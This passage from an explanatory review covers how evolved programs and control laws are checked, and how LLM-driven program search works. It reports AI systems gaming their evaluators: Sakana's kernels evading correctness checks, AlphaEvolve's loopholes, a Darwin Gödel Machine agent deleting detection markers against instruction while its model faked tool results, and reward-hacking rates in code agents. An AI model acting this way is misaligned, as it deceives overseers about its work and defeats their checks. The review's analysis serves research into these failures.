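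GenProg, which uses genetic programming to repair faulty software, exposed gaps in the tests used to score its programs. It alters a faulty program at random and scores each version by how many tests it passes. In one experiment, the program was supposed to sort a list of numbers, and the tests checked that the output was in order. One evolved version passed by returning an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Nobody had written a test for missing numbers because human programmers would never have thought of dropping them. In another project, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and used none.

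In another GenProg experiment, the score compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files on the same computer. After several generations, many programs had perfect scores even though they were still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and the comparison then gave every program a perfect score. A better cost function would not have prevented this, so the researchers had to block candidate programs from accessing the answer files.

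Robert Feldt encountered a simulator fault while evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software controls how hard the brakes resist. Feldt wanted a smooth stop, and the score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Near-perfect programs appeared almost immediately, which was suspicious for a hard problem. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number overflowed and wrapped around to zero, and the simulator recorded no stress. In reality, that force would have torn the aircraft apart. The experiments in wind tunnels and water channels had no simulator that could fail in this way.

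Charles Ofria studied small programs that copy themselves and compete for room in a computer, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He put each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then copying sped up. The surviving programs copied slowly in the test environment and quickly outside it, because the two environments supplied different inputs.

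Programs could pass the test without any awareness of being tested, because any mutation that made fast copying depend on an input absent from the test would survive and then spread. Ofria next made the test inputs resemble those in the main environment. Programs then evolved that randomly skipped the steps that sped up copying, so some passed each test by luck. Monitoring the copying rate in the main environment finally solved the problem, because there was no longer a separate test to pass.

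One of the unexpected controllers was useful. Antoine Cully, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and their colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to have many different gaits, so that it could keep walking after damage. They searched for gaits that used each foot to varying degrees, including not at all, though they had assumed that walking without using the feet was impossible. The search found a gait in which the robot flipped over and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. This was an odd way to meet the request, but a robot with broken feet could use it.

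### How far the stories can be trusted

One sound case is enough to show that evolution can meet the score and miss the intent, and this collection contains many. Lehman and colleagues describe the accounts, which come first-hand from more than 50 researchers, as fact-checked. The faults also make sense mechanically, since an empty list does pass a test for order and numbers in computers do overflow.

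The collection cannot show how often such results occur. Lehman and colleagues asked mailing lists for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and published the "greatest hits", so the sample excluded ordinary runs. If the people on those lists had run 1,000 searches between them, 90 strange results would be 9 percent, but if they had run a million, it would be about one in 11,000. Lehman and colleagues write that the stories show "how common and widespread" such results are. The cases span many laboratories and kinds of system, which supports "widespread", but supporting "common" would require a count of the runs in which nothing odd occurred.

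Lehman and colleagues sort the 32 stories into four groups. Three of the groups are badly specified scores, bugs that evolution exposed, and results that exceeded the researchers' expectations. Counting all 32 as cheating would therefore include successes like the elbow-walking robot. Surprise is also hard to judge from outside because, as Lehman and colleagues warn, a result tends to look obvious once someone has explained it.

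A researcher who finds that a program has deleted its answer files usually fixes the fault and runs the search again, and the published paper describes only the second run. The ordinary literature therefore probably contains too few such cases. Lehman and colleagues give this selective reporting as their reason for making the collection, which contains only surprises.

Koza's list of 76 successes has the same weakness with the opposite slant, because it does not count the attempts that failed. The list includes the second-derivative controller and software repair, the field of GenProg. Even for that controller, one run cannot show whether a second derivative was a likely outcome or an accident. Soltoggio ran the genetic algorithm 50 times but stopped a run when bang-bang control appeared, so those runs cannot show how often a search would have ended with gentler control.

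A proper count of how often this happens would fix the tasks and cost functions in advance, run every search, and have someone inspect each winning program without relying on its score. The experiments by Pan and colleagues, which found hacking in five of nine settings, come closer to this than the anecdotes do. But their proxies were deliberately flawed, so the result doesn't estimate how often hacking occurs when an engineer has tried to write a good cost function.

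Even a careful count would include only the cases that someone noticed. An empty list or a set of missing files is obvious to anyone who looks. But the two-lag controller looked like a success to the people who evolved it, and an outsider discovered its weakness by rebuilding it and then retuning the competing controller.

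## How evolved laws are checked

Few evolved laws get the scrutiny that Soltoggio gave the two-lag controller. Experimenters more often rerun a law, measure its effect in another way or under other conditions, and try to interpret its formula. If they have equations for the plant, they can also try to prove that the law works.

### Running the law again

Suppose a generation contains 500 equally good laws, and noise gives each measured cost a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the lowest measured cost will be about three standard deviations below the true cost, so the law that seems best will look about 0.15 better than it is. By comparison, when Duriez and colleagues controlled two mixing streams of air, the evolved law beat the best timer by only 0.06.

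Their re-tests of the five best laws reduce this selection error, but the size of the reduction depends on whether the first score stays in the average. *Frequency selection by feedback control in a turbulent shear flow* (Parezanović, Cordier and colleagues, 2016) describes software that keeps the first score. It tests each of the five best laws five more times and keeps a running average of every score a law has received.

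In the example, the first scores of the five finalists are too good by about 0.13 on average. Averaging each first score with five others reduces this bias to about 0.022. The experimenter then picks the best of the five averages, which are still noisy, and this second selection adds about the same amount of bias again.

| Score used for the winner | Average bias |
|---|---|
| First trial only | 0.15 |
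| First trial and five new ones | 0.044 |
| Five new trials only | 0.026 |
| New trials made after the winner is chosen | 0 |

Re-testing the five highest-scoring laws corrects scores that were high by luck, but it misses good laws that bad luck kept out of the top five. If one of the 500 laws is truly better than the rest by 0.05, it has only about a 3 percent chance of scoring best and a 9 percent chance of reaching the top five.

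Real noise can be larger than in this example. Parezanović and colleagues scored each law by the ratio of its result to that of the uncontrolled flow, and their best scores were around 2. Repeated measurements of the same control had a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.2. If a generation had 50 equally good laws, the law with the best score would look 0.18 to 0.45 better than it was. The software measures a surviving law again in every generation, so the effect of a lucky early score gradually averages out.

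The team also repeated the whole search five times for each of two objectives, and all five searches for a given objective settled on the same frequency. This is a stronger check than re-testing one winning law, because it shows that the result did not depend on chance events early in one run. But each set of five searches used the same sensors and objective, so a fault in either would have affected all five.

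### Measuring in another place

The mixing-layer experiments show how much a score can depend on sensor placement. In the wind tunnel, 96 tiny jets at the edge of a plate disturb the layer where a fast and a slow stream of air meet. Duriez and colleagues placed 24 hot-wire sensors half a meter downstream, and the control laws could use signals from nine of them. The score J was 1/W, where W was the approximate width of the layer.

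| | No control | Best timer | Evolved law |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Width | 100% | 154% | 170% |
| Actuation cost (timer = 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.48 |

Duriez and colleagues say this outperformed the timer by 16 percent, but the gap is 16 percentage points, and the layer was about 10 percent wider than under the timer. *Closed-Loop Turbulence Control Using Machine Learning* (Duriez, Parezanović and colleagues, 2014), an earlier account of the experiment, gives widths of 167 and 155 percent and a 46 percent saving in air. J did not include the air supply, so the saving was an unplanned benefit.

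The timer kept the jets on for half of each cycle, at about 9 hertz. The evolved law pulsed at a similar average rate, so it must have saved air mostly through shorter pulses. A timer with shorter pulses would also have saved air, but it probably wouldn't have widened the layer as much. Parezanović and colleagues later tested timers that kept the jets on for 15, 30, 50 and 70 percent of the cycle, and at the same distance the layer was widest with 50 percent. The evolved law's 16-point advantage in width is still uncertain, because single trials in the later study varied by about that much.

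For most of that study, the team moved the sensors to 20 centimeters behind the plate and used 19 hot wires, seven of which the laws could read. One set of searches maximized W and the other maximized K, the total strength of the fluctuations at all 19 wires. In the slower of two flows, the best timer for W ran at 21 hertz and the best for K at 12 hertz. The laws evolved for W pulsed at about 20 hertz and those for K at about 12 hertz, and they matched the timers' scores to within 5 percent.

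The laws had no clock input. Each pulse of the jets created a vortex, the stream carried it to the wires, and its arrival triggered the next pulse.

Smoke pictures of the flow under various timers show why W and K favor different frequencies. When vortices follow each other closely, neighbors merge in pairs, which spreads their fluctuations over more wires. Theory predicts merging when the spacing is less than about 3.5 times the thickness of the layer. For the slow flow, the law for K spaced its vortices 20 centimeters apart, above the limit of 13.8, while the law for W spaced them 11.4 centimeters apart, below its limit of 16.6.

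The smoke pictures also show that where vortices merge depends on the pulse frequency, so the best frequency for W is the one that makes them merge at the wires. With the wires at half a meter, that was 9 hertz instead of 21. An engineer who wanted thorough mixing along the whole tunnel might not get it from a law that scored well at either distance, and repeating the trials would not reveal the problem. Parezanović and colleagues instead wanted to learn which frequencies feedback could select, and they call both objectives arbitrary.

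All seven wires that the laws could read also contributed to the score, so a search could favor a law that changes the readings at those wires without having the intended effect elsewhere. In an appendix, the team considers using wires at different distances for the law and the score. They had measured how strongly each wire responded to a timer at each frequency, and they argue that feedback can sustain a frequency only if the flow amplifies it enough at the wires the law reads. To improve the score, the frequency must also be strong at the wires used for the score.

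By this argument, a law that read wires at 20 centimeters could probably improve a score measured at 50 centimeters, where the best frequencies were 5 hertz for K and 9 hertz for W. If the law instead read wires at 50 centimeters and the score were measured at 20, the law could probably still produce the 12 hertz that K needs, but not the 21 hertz that W needs, because the flow no longer amplifies that frequency at 50 centimeters.

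These are predictions from tests with timers, and the team did not run a search with separate sensors. When they moved all the wires to 50 centimeters and searched again, the new laws pulsed at about 9 and 4.5 hertz, close to the frequencies of the best timers there, but less regularly. The appendix therefore gives good reason to think laws could work with separate sensors, but it includes no test of whether the laws the team found would have scored as well on wires not used in the search.

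### Trying the law under new conditions

Parezanović and colleagues also took a law evolved to maximize W when the average speed of the two streams was 4.5 meters per second and ran it unchanged at 2.4 meters per second. The table gives the width as a multiple of the uncontrolled width at the same speed, so higher is better.

| | Fast flow | Slow flow |
|---|---|---|
| Timer tuned for the fast flow (35 hertz) | 1.94 | 1.40 |
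| Law evolved in the fast flow | 1.81 | 1.91 |
| Timer tuned for the slow flow (21 hertz) | – | 2.49 |

In the flow where it evolved, the law did slightly worse than the timer, but the difference was within the scatter. In the slow flow, it did much better than the unadjusted timer because its pulses slowed to about 21 hertz without any change to the formula. It achieved about 61 percent of the improvement possible with the best timer for that flow, while the unadjusted timer achieved 27 percent. The reverse test, from slow to fast, gave similar results. The evolved law for the backward-facing step was similarly robust.

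As with the step, the law beat only a timer that could not adjust to the new speed. Engineers can also use extremum seeking, which keeps adjusting a timer's settings in whichever direction improves the result. According to the 2014 account, extremum seeking reached the same width as the best timer in this tunnel. In the slow flow, it might have approached 2.49 and beaten the evolved law.

Parezanović and colleagues offer two explanations for the robustness. Averaging over many noisy trials may favor laws that cope with disturbances in general, or the law may rely mainly on the seventh wire, which responds most strongly to 35 hertz in the fast flow and to about 21 hertz in the slow one. The second explanation is more convincing because it accounts for the exact frequencies.

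Designers who want robustness can also include several conditions in the cost function. This makes a robust law more likely, but an independent check then requires conditions that the search never used. Even then, passing a test under one condition doesn't show that the law will work under others. A law that works at two speeds may still fail when the sensors drift, and the team says its results hold only if the sensors don't drift.

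### Reading the formula

Despite the method's promise of readable formulas, some evolved laws are as hard to follow as the oscillator law of Duriez and colleagues. Parezanović and colleagues evolved this one to widen the slow mixing layer:

b = sin(exp(s₁₉ × exp(s₁²) − s₁₆) − cos(exp(s₁₃) × s₁² × s₁₉ × s₁₆))

Each s is the difference between the air speed at one wire and its average. The jets' valves open when b is positive and close otherwise, so only the sign of b matters. When the readings are small, the inner exponential is close to 1 + s₁₉ − s₁₆ and the cosine is close to 1, so b has nearly the same sign as s₁₉ − s₁₆. Most of the formula therefore has little effect on the valves, which open roughly when the reading at wire 19 exceeds the one at wire 16.

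Because so many formulas share a sign, comparing formulas is a poor way to tell whether two laws differ. Parezanović and colleagues compared the laws' valve signals instead. They computed each signal's frequency spectrum and treated two laws as equivalent if their spectra had a correlation above 0.95. Within a single experiment, they found 1,151 matches for the best law in the fast flow. All of the matches used wire 7, and the other wires appeared about as often as one another.

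That best law is much shorter:

b = s₇ × exp(s₄ − s₁) + s₄

Anyone can read the law's formula, but the formula alone does not reveal that the law will pulse at 35 hertz. The frequency comes from feedback between the law and the flow, and the same formula gives 21 hertz when the air moves more slowly. Knowing that wire 7 is the main sensor is not enough to predict the frequency either, since another law in the same experiment also depended on wire 7 but pulsed at 45 hertz.

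Plotting what a law does is often more useful than reading it. The step law, with its single input, needed only one graph. For laws with several inputs, the team recorded the sensor readings and the valve signal over time and looked for a simple rule that reproduced the signal. For the law above, they found that a weighted sum does well:

−0.34s₁ + 1.27s₄ + 0.94s₇

The plots suggest that wire 7 carries the main signal and that wire 4 smooths out its noise. The extra wires also adjust the share of time the valves are open. Wire 7 alone would have opened them 60 percent of the time and wire 4 alone 54 percent, while the full law opened them 55 percent. A suitable constant could have made the same adjustment, so Parezanović and colleagues regard the choice of extra wires as an idiosyncrasy of genetic programming.

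A fitted rule is reliable only for situations like those in the recording. The team fitted theirs to data recorded after the law had brought the flow into its regular rhythm, so their rule may not describe how that rhythm starts. They call the start-up a "crucial missing link". Matching spectra is also an incomplete check, because two signals can contain the same frequencies and still differ in timing.

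The team recommends searching for short laws from the start by ranking candidates on both performance and simplicity. This would remove some unnecessary terms, but a short formula can still behave in ways a reader would not predict, as the 35-hertz law shows.

### Proving that a law works

A proof can cover every starting point in a region, whereas trials and plots cover only the situations that someone has tried. In *Formal Synthesis of Analytic Controllers for Sampled-Data Systems via Genetic Programming*, Verdier and Mazo (2018) combined the evolution of controllers with such proofs. Their 2020 paper, *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming*, extended the method to plants that can jump from one state to another.

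The designer specifies a set of starting states, a safe set that the plant must not leave and a goal set that it must reach. The search then evolves a control law together with a second formula, V, which serves as a certificate. For a plant without jumps, V has to meet three conditions:

- V is zero or negative at every starting state.
- V is positive everywhere on the edge of the safe set.
- Wherever V is zero or negative and the plant is outside the goal, V keeps falling at no less than some fixed rate.

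Together these conditions guarantee the result. V starts at or below zero and falls, so the plant can never reach the edge, where V is positive. V also can't fall forever within a bounded region, so the plant must eventually reach the goal.

For example, a plant with a single state x follows dx/dt = x + u, so x moves away from zero without control. The law is u = −2x. The plant starts between −0.5 and 0.5, must stay between −1 and 1, and has to get within 0.1 of zero. V = x² − 0.5 is a valid certificate, since it is at most −0.25 at the start, equals 0.5 at x = ±1, and decreases outside the goal. Under the law, dx/dt = −x, so V falls at a rate of 2x², which is at least 0.02 outside the goal. The plant therefore reaches the goal within 12 units of time from any permitted start.

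For harder plants, the computer has to find both formulas:

1. It writes a batch of random pairs, each with a law and a candidate V, and tunes the constants in them.
2. It checks the conditions at a limited sample of states and scores each pair by how badly it violates them.
3. If a pair passes at every sampled state, a program called a solver tries to prove the conditions for all states.
4. If the proof fails, the solver returns a small region where a condition is violated or very nearly violated. The computer adds states from this region to the sample, so later pairs have to pass there too.
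5. Selection, mutation and crossover produce the next batch, and the cycle repeats until a pair has a complete proof or the permitted generations run out.

A state returned in step 4 is called a counterexample. It makes the search harder where the last candidate was weak, whereas repeating a trial only measures known performance more accurately. Only a pair with a complete proof can get the top score, so a perfect score can't be due to chance. But the search may fail to find such a pair even when one exists.

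In *Formal synthesis of closed-form sampled-data controllers for nonlinear continuous-time systems*, Verdier, Kochdumper and colleagues (2020) check laws by computing a reachable set instead of using a certificate. The set contains every state the plant could be in at each moment, given all permitted starting states and disturbances. It usually also includes some states the plant cannot reach, so the check may reject a sound law but should not accept a faulty one.

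One example is a simulated car that has one second to turn left. Its starting position can vary by 0.4 in each direction, and it has to finish in a rectangle of 0.05 by 0.02. The search began with seven simulated starts. Whenever a law succeeded on all seven, a second round of genetic programming evolved disturbances intended to make it fail. The first law to withstand these disturbances still failed verification because its reachable set extended beyond the rectangle.

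The software then picked a starting state that led outside, evolved a disturbance to go with it and added both to the simulations. Most of the ten runs needed about three such rounds to produce a law with a proof, but one needed 20. So passing tests designed to break a law was weaker evidence than it may seem.

In *Automatic Design of Robust Optimal Controller for Interval Plants Using Genetic Programming*, Chen and Lu check stability with an existing theorem instead of a solver. They consider linear plants whose coefficients can each lie anywhere in a known range. Kharitonov's theorem and its extensions make it possible to check the stability of this infinite family by checking 32 smaller families. A candidate that fails gets a large penalty, and the search ranks the others by their worst-case error. Chen and Lu point out that researchers had tested earlier evolved controllers only at the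 ends of the ranges, which does not guarantee stability in between.

### What a proof leaves out

All three methods need equations for the plant, which the original method was designed to avoid. To prove something about every possible state, a solver has to calculate how the plant would move from states that nobody has observed. For the mixing layer, Parezanović and colleagues tried and failed to fit a linear model of how the flow responds to the jets.

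A valid proof may not apply to the real plant if the equations it assumes are wrong. Suppose the one-state plant actually obeys dx/dt = 3x + u. Under the proved law, this becomes dx/dt = x, so x grows and leaves the safe set. Verdier and colleagues allow for some uncertainty by including bounded disturbances, and Chen and Lu do so by using ranges for the coefficients. In both cases, the designer still has to choose bounds wide enough to include the real plant.

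A proof also covers only what the designer specified. The car's permitted starting speeds run from 19.9 to 20.2, so the guarantee does not extend to a car that starts at 20.3. The general method of Verdier and colleagues sets no limit on the commands unless the designer adds one. The first law for the car, which failed verification, multiplies an error in forward position by about 84, so a car that started 0.2 too far forward would get a command to brake at about 17. If the units are meters and seconds, that is 1.7 times the acceleration of gravity, more than an ordinary car can manage. If the designer forgot the limit, a later law could have the same fault and still pass verification. Koza's group left similar gaps in the tests for the two-lag controller, and proving that the controller passed those tests would not have closed them.

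## Program search in which a language model writes the changes

Newer program searches keep the cycle of genetic programming, but a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes the changes. It can read instructions and write working code. The best-known of these systems is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) present it in *AlphaEvolve* as an extension of genetic programming.

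### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

The user gives AlphaEvolve a starting program, with markers around the parts that may change, and an evaluator, a second program that runs each candidate and returns one or more scores. The user can also add a description of the problem, equations or relevant papers. AlphaEvolve maximizes its scores, whereas lower values of J are better.

In an illustrative example from Novikov and colleagues, the task is to improve a program that trains a neural network to classify images. One cycle goes as follows:

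1. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from its database of scored programs, along with other programs for inspiration. Here the parent gets 86.2 percent of images right and an earlier program gets 79.6 percent.
2. It puts both programs and their scores into a prompt that asks for an improvement.
3. The language model replies with a short explanation and a list of edits, each giving a passage to find and the text to replace it with. Here it makes the network larger and adds a penalty on large weights.
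4. The software applies the edits, and the evaluator runs the new program. Users can put cheap tests first so that weak candidates never reach the expensive ones.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores.

The database favors programs with high scores but also preserves variety, partly by keeping programs in separate groups. AlphaEvolve used this method to find a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. Since 1969, the best general method had needed 49.

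Other groups have built similar systems, many of them open to anyone. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. Google also offers AlphaEvolve as a service. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the service supplies the language models, the database and the software that writes the prompts, but users must provide the evaluator themselves.

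### How informed changes differ from random ones

A language model that had read what s₂ stood for would probably not have suggested the mutation that made the heating law cut the heat when the hall was cooling. A search that produces fewer useless candidates needs fewer trials. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of suggestions from its models, while its predecessor FunSearch, which used smaller models and gave them less information, needed millions.

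The prompt can also steer the search in a way that a mutation rate can't. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. One was to find the smallest set of points with a certain property in a grid of q² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The team then ran it again with the same task and evaluator, but mentioned in the prompt that leaving out about q^1.5 points was possible, which is far more when q is large. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually found sets that left out the full number.

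Novikov and colleagues tested whether evolution is needed when the model already knows so much. They gave the model the same starting program every time, and the results were worse on both of the problems they tried. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, argue that such comparisons often overstate the benefit of evolution. They compared three evolutionary systems with independent attempts written from the task description alone. An evolutionary step used about six times as many tokens, the units of text that determine a model's running cost, because its prompt also contained earlier programs. At equal token cost, evolution improved results by 5 percent or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. The other three, all on one geometry problem, showed gains of 23 to 28 percent. With a different language model, evolution improved results by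 an average of 30 percent on three of the tasks. The value of evolution therefore depends on the task and the model, and on some tasks the model's prior knowledge largely replaces the many generations used in genetic programming.

### Exploits of the evaluator

A program search can exploit anything its evaluator does not check. Several teams have published cases of this in enough detail to show what went wrong.

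Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in their mathematical searches with AlphaEvolve. The score measured how good each object was, but the objects also had to satisfy certain conditions exactly. Some conditions, such as a function never being negative, have to hold everywhere, but a computer can check only a limited number of points. For example, the function −sin²(100πx) is zero at every hundredth and negative everywhere in between, so it would pass a test at those points. AlphaEvolve found loopholes of this general kind. Some of its evaluators also relied on cheap language models, whose unreliable answers it could exploit.

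The team advises designing evaluators more carefully, and the matrix result shows one way to do so. The evaluator rounded each coefficient to the nearest whole or half number before checking the algorithm, so that only an exact algorithm could pass. Without this step, an approximate algorithm could have looked correct within rounding error.

In February 2025, the startup Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a final stage combined parts of earlier kernels, much like crossover. The score rewarded speed, and the evaluation code was supposed to check that each kernel gave the right answer. Sakana AI reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones.

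Outside readers then ran the kernels. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a news report on the blog Kowatek. In a correction quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company said that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Outsiders found the fault by rerunning the result, as with Soltoggio's analysis of the two-lag controller.

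*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied program search to a coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. The agent rewrites its own code, but not the language model inside it, and an archive keeps the working versions. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems the agent solved on a software benchmark rose from 20 to 50 percent.

In a side experiment, the researchers wanted to stop the language model from reporting tool use that had not happened. It sometimes claimed to have run tests and made up the results. To detect this, the agent's software inserted special markers whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each version of the agent could score up to 2 points, the first for avoiding such imitations and the second for using tools every time.

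One version scored a perfect 2.0 after two rounds of changes by removing the markers that the detector looked for, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still invent tool use. The best version that did not game the score got 1.67, so choosing by score alone would have picked the wrong version. The researchers could see the edit in the archived code. They had hidden the detector's code from the agent because gaming was more frequent when the agent could see it, but this did not prevent the removal of the markers. GenProg's deletion of its answer files was similar, since it also removed evidence that the evaluator needed.

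Two later cases have more ordinary causes. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), programs chose which parts of a language model's working memory to keep within a fixed budget. The evaluator did not check whether programs kept to the budget, and one evolved program returned a selection of the wrong size. The search software also did not enforce the markers around the editable code, and its standard prompt did not mention them. The researchers added the missing check, corrected the affected programs and reran the test. When a second exploit appeared late in a long run, they discarded the program that used it and reported an earlier one. They concede that a single run cannot show whether the earlier program succeeded reliably or by luck, so selection error remained possible after they removed the exploit.

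*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) used a task called Cloudcast, in which a program plans how to send data between cloud data centers. The score was meant to reward a good planning method. Some programs instead located the evaluator's functions while running, used them to score several plans, and returned the best. The researchers noticed this by reading the code. Programs without the exploit scored at most about 0.01, and those with it usually exceeded 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. This cutoff is crude because it would also discard a legitimate program that scored above it and keep any exploit that scored below it.

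### How often exploits win

These cases have the same weakness as the stories from digital evolution, because nobody counted the searches in which nothing went wrong. Oved and colleagues did count them, by checking whether the best program from each of nearly 600 runs did the task.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling database transactions | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
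| Cloudcast | A plan that sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | A plan that misstated its own price | 2 of 113 |
| Running a language-model service | A server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Packing circles in a square | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Placing points in a triangle | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

About 5 percent of all runs ended with an invalid winner. The last two evaluators checked the programs' output themselves, and no exploit won on either of those tasks.

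A small share of bad runs can determine the published result, because researchers usually report the best run. On the transaction task, one system appeared to beat independent sampling by a factor of 5.06, but its winning program had placed only 3 of the 300 transactions. Without such programs, the factor was 1.02. If each run has a 2.5 percent chance of ending in an exploit, as on this task, 40 independent runs have about a 64 percent chance of producing at least one. When the exploit scores several times higher than any legitimate program, it becomes the reported result.

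Selection also spreads exploits within a run. In the worst transaction run, the top 69 programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates scored at the level that exploit produced. Tournament selection in genetic programming spreads exploits in the same way.

The rates also depend on the language model. When Oved and colleagues repeated the three computer-systems tasks with another model, they found no exploits among 118 winning programs on the transaction task, but three winning programs on Cloudcast reported their prices incorrectly.

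*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports much higher numbers. Agents improved programs against a public set of tests while the researchers kept a second, more realistic set hidden. On a benchmark of graphics-chip kernels, 73.8 percent of the optimizations raised the public score without any gain on the hidden tests. On a benchmark of harder algorithmic problems, the share was 46.8 percent. The share also grew with the length of the search, from 26.4 percent after 10 steps to 57.8 percent after 100.

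The study counts all of these as reward hacking, but its definition also covers programs that happen to suit the public tests or got a lucky measurement, since they too gain on one set and not the other. Some of the 73.8 percent is therefore probably overfitting or selection error. In each case the program is no better than before, but the remedies differ. More varied tests help against overfitting, and repeated measurements help against luck. If a program skips the correctness check, the evaluator needs to be fixed.

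Such results are unsurprising because weak evaluators are common. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for coding agents. Leading models could exploit the scoring of 323 of them, or 16 percent, after seeing only the task description and not the evaluator's code.

The search system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) has a second agent read each candidate that passes the evaluator and exclude suspected exploits from breeding. This should stop an exploit from spreading if the second agent recognizes it. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, asking an agent to criticize its own work cut the rate of reward hacking on the kernel benchmark by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but had no consistent effect on the other benchmark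 and sometimes made things worse.

### Control laws written by coding agents

*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* applies this kind of search to the problem that Duriez and colleagues studied. It covers 13 simulated flows and simple dynamical systems, including air behind a cylinder, a falling film of liquid and turbulent flow in a channel. For each one, a coding agent wrote a control law, ran it, studied the results and revised it. The agent kept a record of scores, plots and failed ideas, so it had much more information than one number per trial. The method is still a search over programs guided by scores, but it has no crossover and no population competing in tournaments.

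The benchmark was a set of neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Both methods had the same sensors, actuators and number of simulation steps, and steps from trials that the agent cut short still counted toward its total. The agent could not change the simulator or the reward, read hidden variables, copy the simulator to look ahead, or use a neural network as the controller. The researchers warn that without such rules an agent might exploit flaws in the simulator.

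The agent's laws scored higher than the best neural network on eight plants, about the same on two and lower on three. In the turbulent channel, the law reduced drag by nearly 40 percent, compared with about 30 percent for the best network. At each point on the wall, it computes

s = −0.264 v̂ + 0.211 û

where û is the local flow speed along the channel and v̂ the second velocity component measured there. Both are relative to the average over that wall and scaled by how much they vary. The law then smooths s over neighboring points, subtracts the average so that the wall adds no net flow, and limits the result to between −0.30 and 0.30.

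The researchers removed the parts one at a time to check which ones mattered. Without the scaling, the score fell to between 0.02 and 0.05, and without the û term it fell to between 0.10 and 0.16.

As a second check, the researchers ran the finished cylinder controllers for 400 steps, although the searches had used trials of only 80. The agent's law and one neural network stayed stable, but another network lost control soon after step 80. A cylinder law performed worse when the flow changed. It scored −0.62 when the researchers ran it unchanged at two and a half times the original Reynolds number, and it reached 0.24 only after further search.

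According to the study, the agent found its mechanisms without anyone prescribing them. The instructions didn't prescribe them, but the language model's training text probably included published work on flow control. The negative weight on v̂ resembles opposition control, a method from the 1990s in which the wall pushes against nearby fluid motion. The result is good evidence that an agent can turn such knowledge into a working law, but weaker evidence that it can discover a mechanism new to the field. The search that evolved the law for the water step started without such knowledge.

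*Self-Evolving Scientific Agent Designs Physically Reasoned White-Box Fluid Control* measured the value of prior knowledge more directly. Its search used populations of both agents and controllers to produce control laws for a simulated two-joint swimmer that had to reach a target in the wake of four cylinders. Some searches had access to a "Knowledge Shelf" of established ideas about how fish swim and steer. All of those succeeded, while searches without the shelf were less reliable.

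The researchers then tested the best controller, unchanged, in 12 new settings with different targets, cylinder layouts and flow speeds, and it reached the target every time. Five neural networks that had succeeded in the original setting failed in every test with a moved target or a changed set of cylinders. When the researchers removed the part of the controller that steers by the target's direction, it missed the target from all three starting conditions, which shows that it had been responding to the target and not replaying a memorized path.

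Both studies used simulations, so a control law could still depend on an inaccuracy in the simulated fluid. Testing it on new targets or in longer trials in the same simulator would not reveal that.

In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025), the language model writes the structure of the control law and an ordinary optimizer tunes its numerical parameters. This performed better than leaving both tasks to the model. Adding downhill steps to genetic programming had a similar benefit in the fluidic pinball study. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) also gives the model images of a controller's behavior, so that it can diagnose a failure before proposing a change.

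### What carries over from genetic programming control

Selection by score carries over from genetic programming almost unchanged, along with its side effects. High-scoring programs become parents whether their scores come from merit, luck or an exploit. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent could not edit the fixed rules for choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), newer self-improving systems also let agents edit the procedure that produces the modifications. The evaluator then has to detect faults in the search procedure as well as in the programs it produces.

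Readability carries over in part, and at its best it improves. AlphaEvolve produced this rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centers:

priority = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processing power the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal, and to more when they differ. The rule therefore gives higher priority to machines with plenty of room on which the job would use similar shares of both resources. A job that needs 20 percent of each gets a priority of −2.4, while one that needs 10 percent of the processing power and 40 percent of the memory gets −4.75. Novikov and colleagues tested the rule on data the search had not used. After Google put it into service, the rule recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. The researchers chose this approach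 over reinforcement learning partly because engineers could understand and debug the result.

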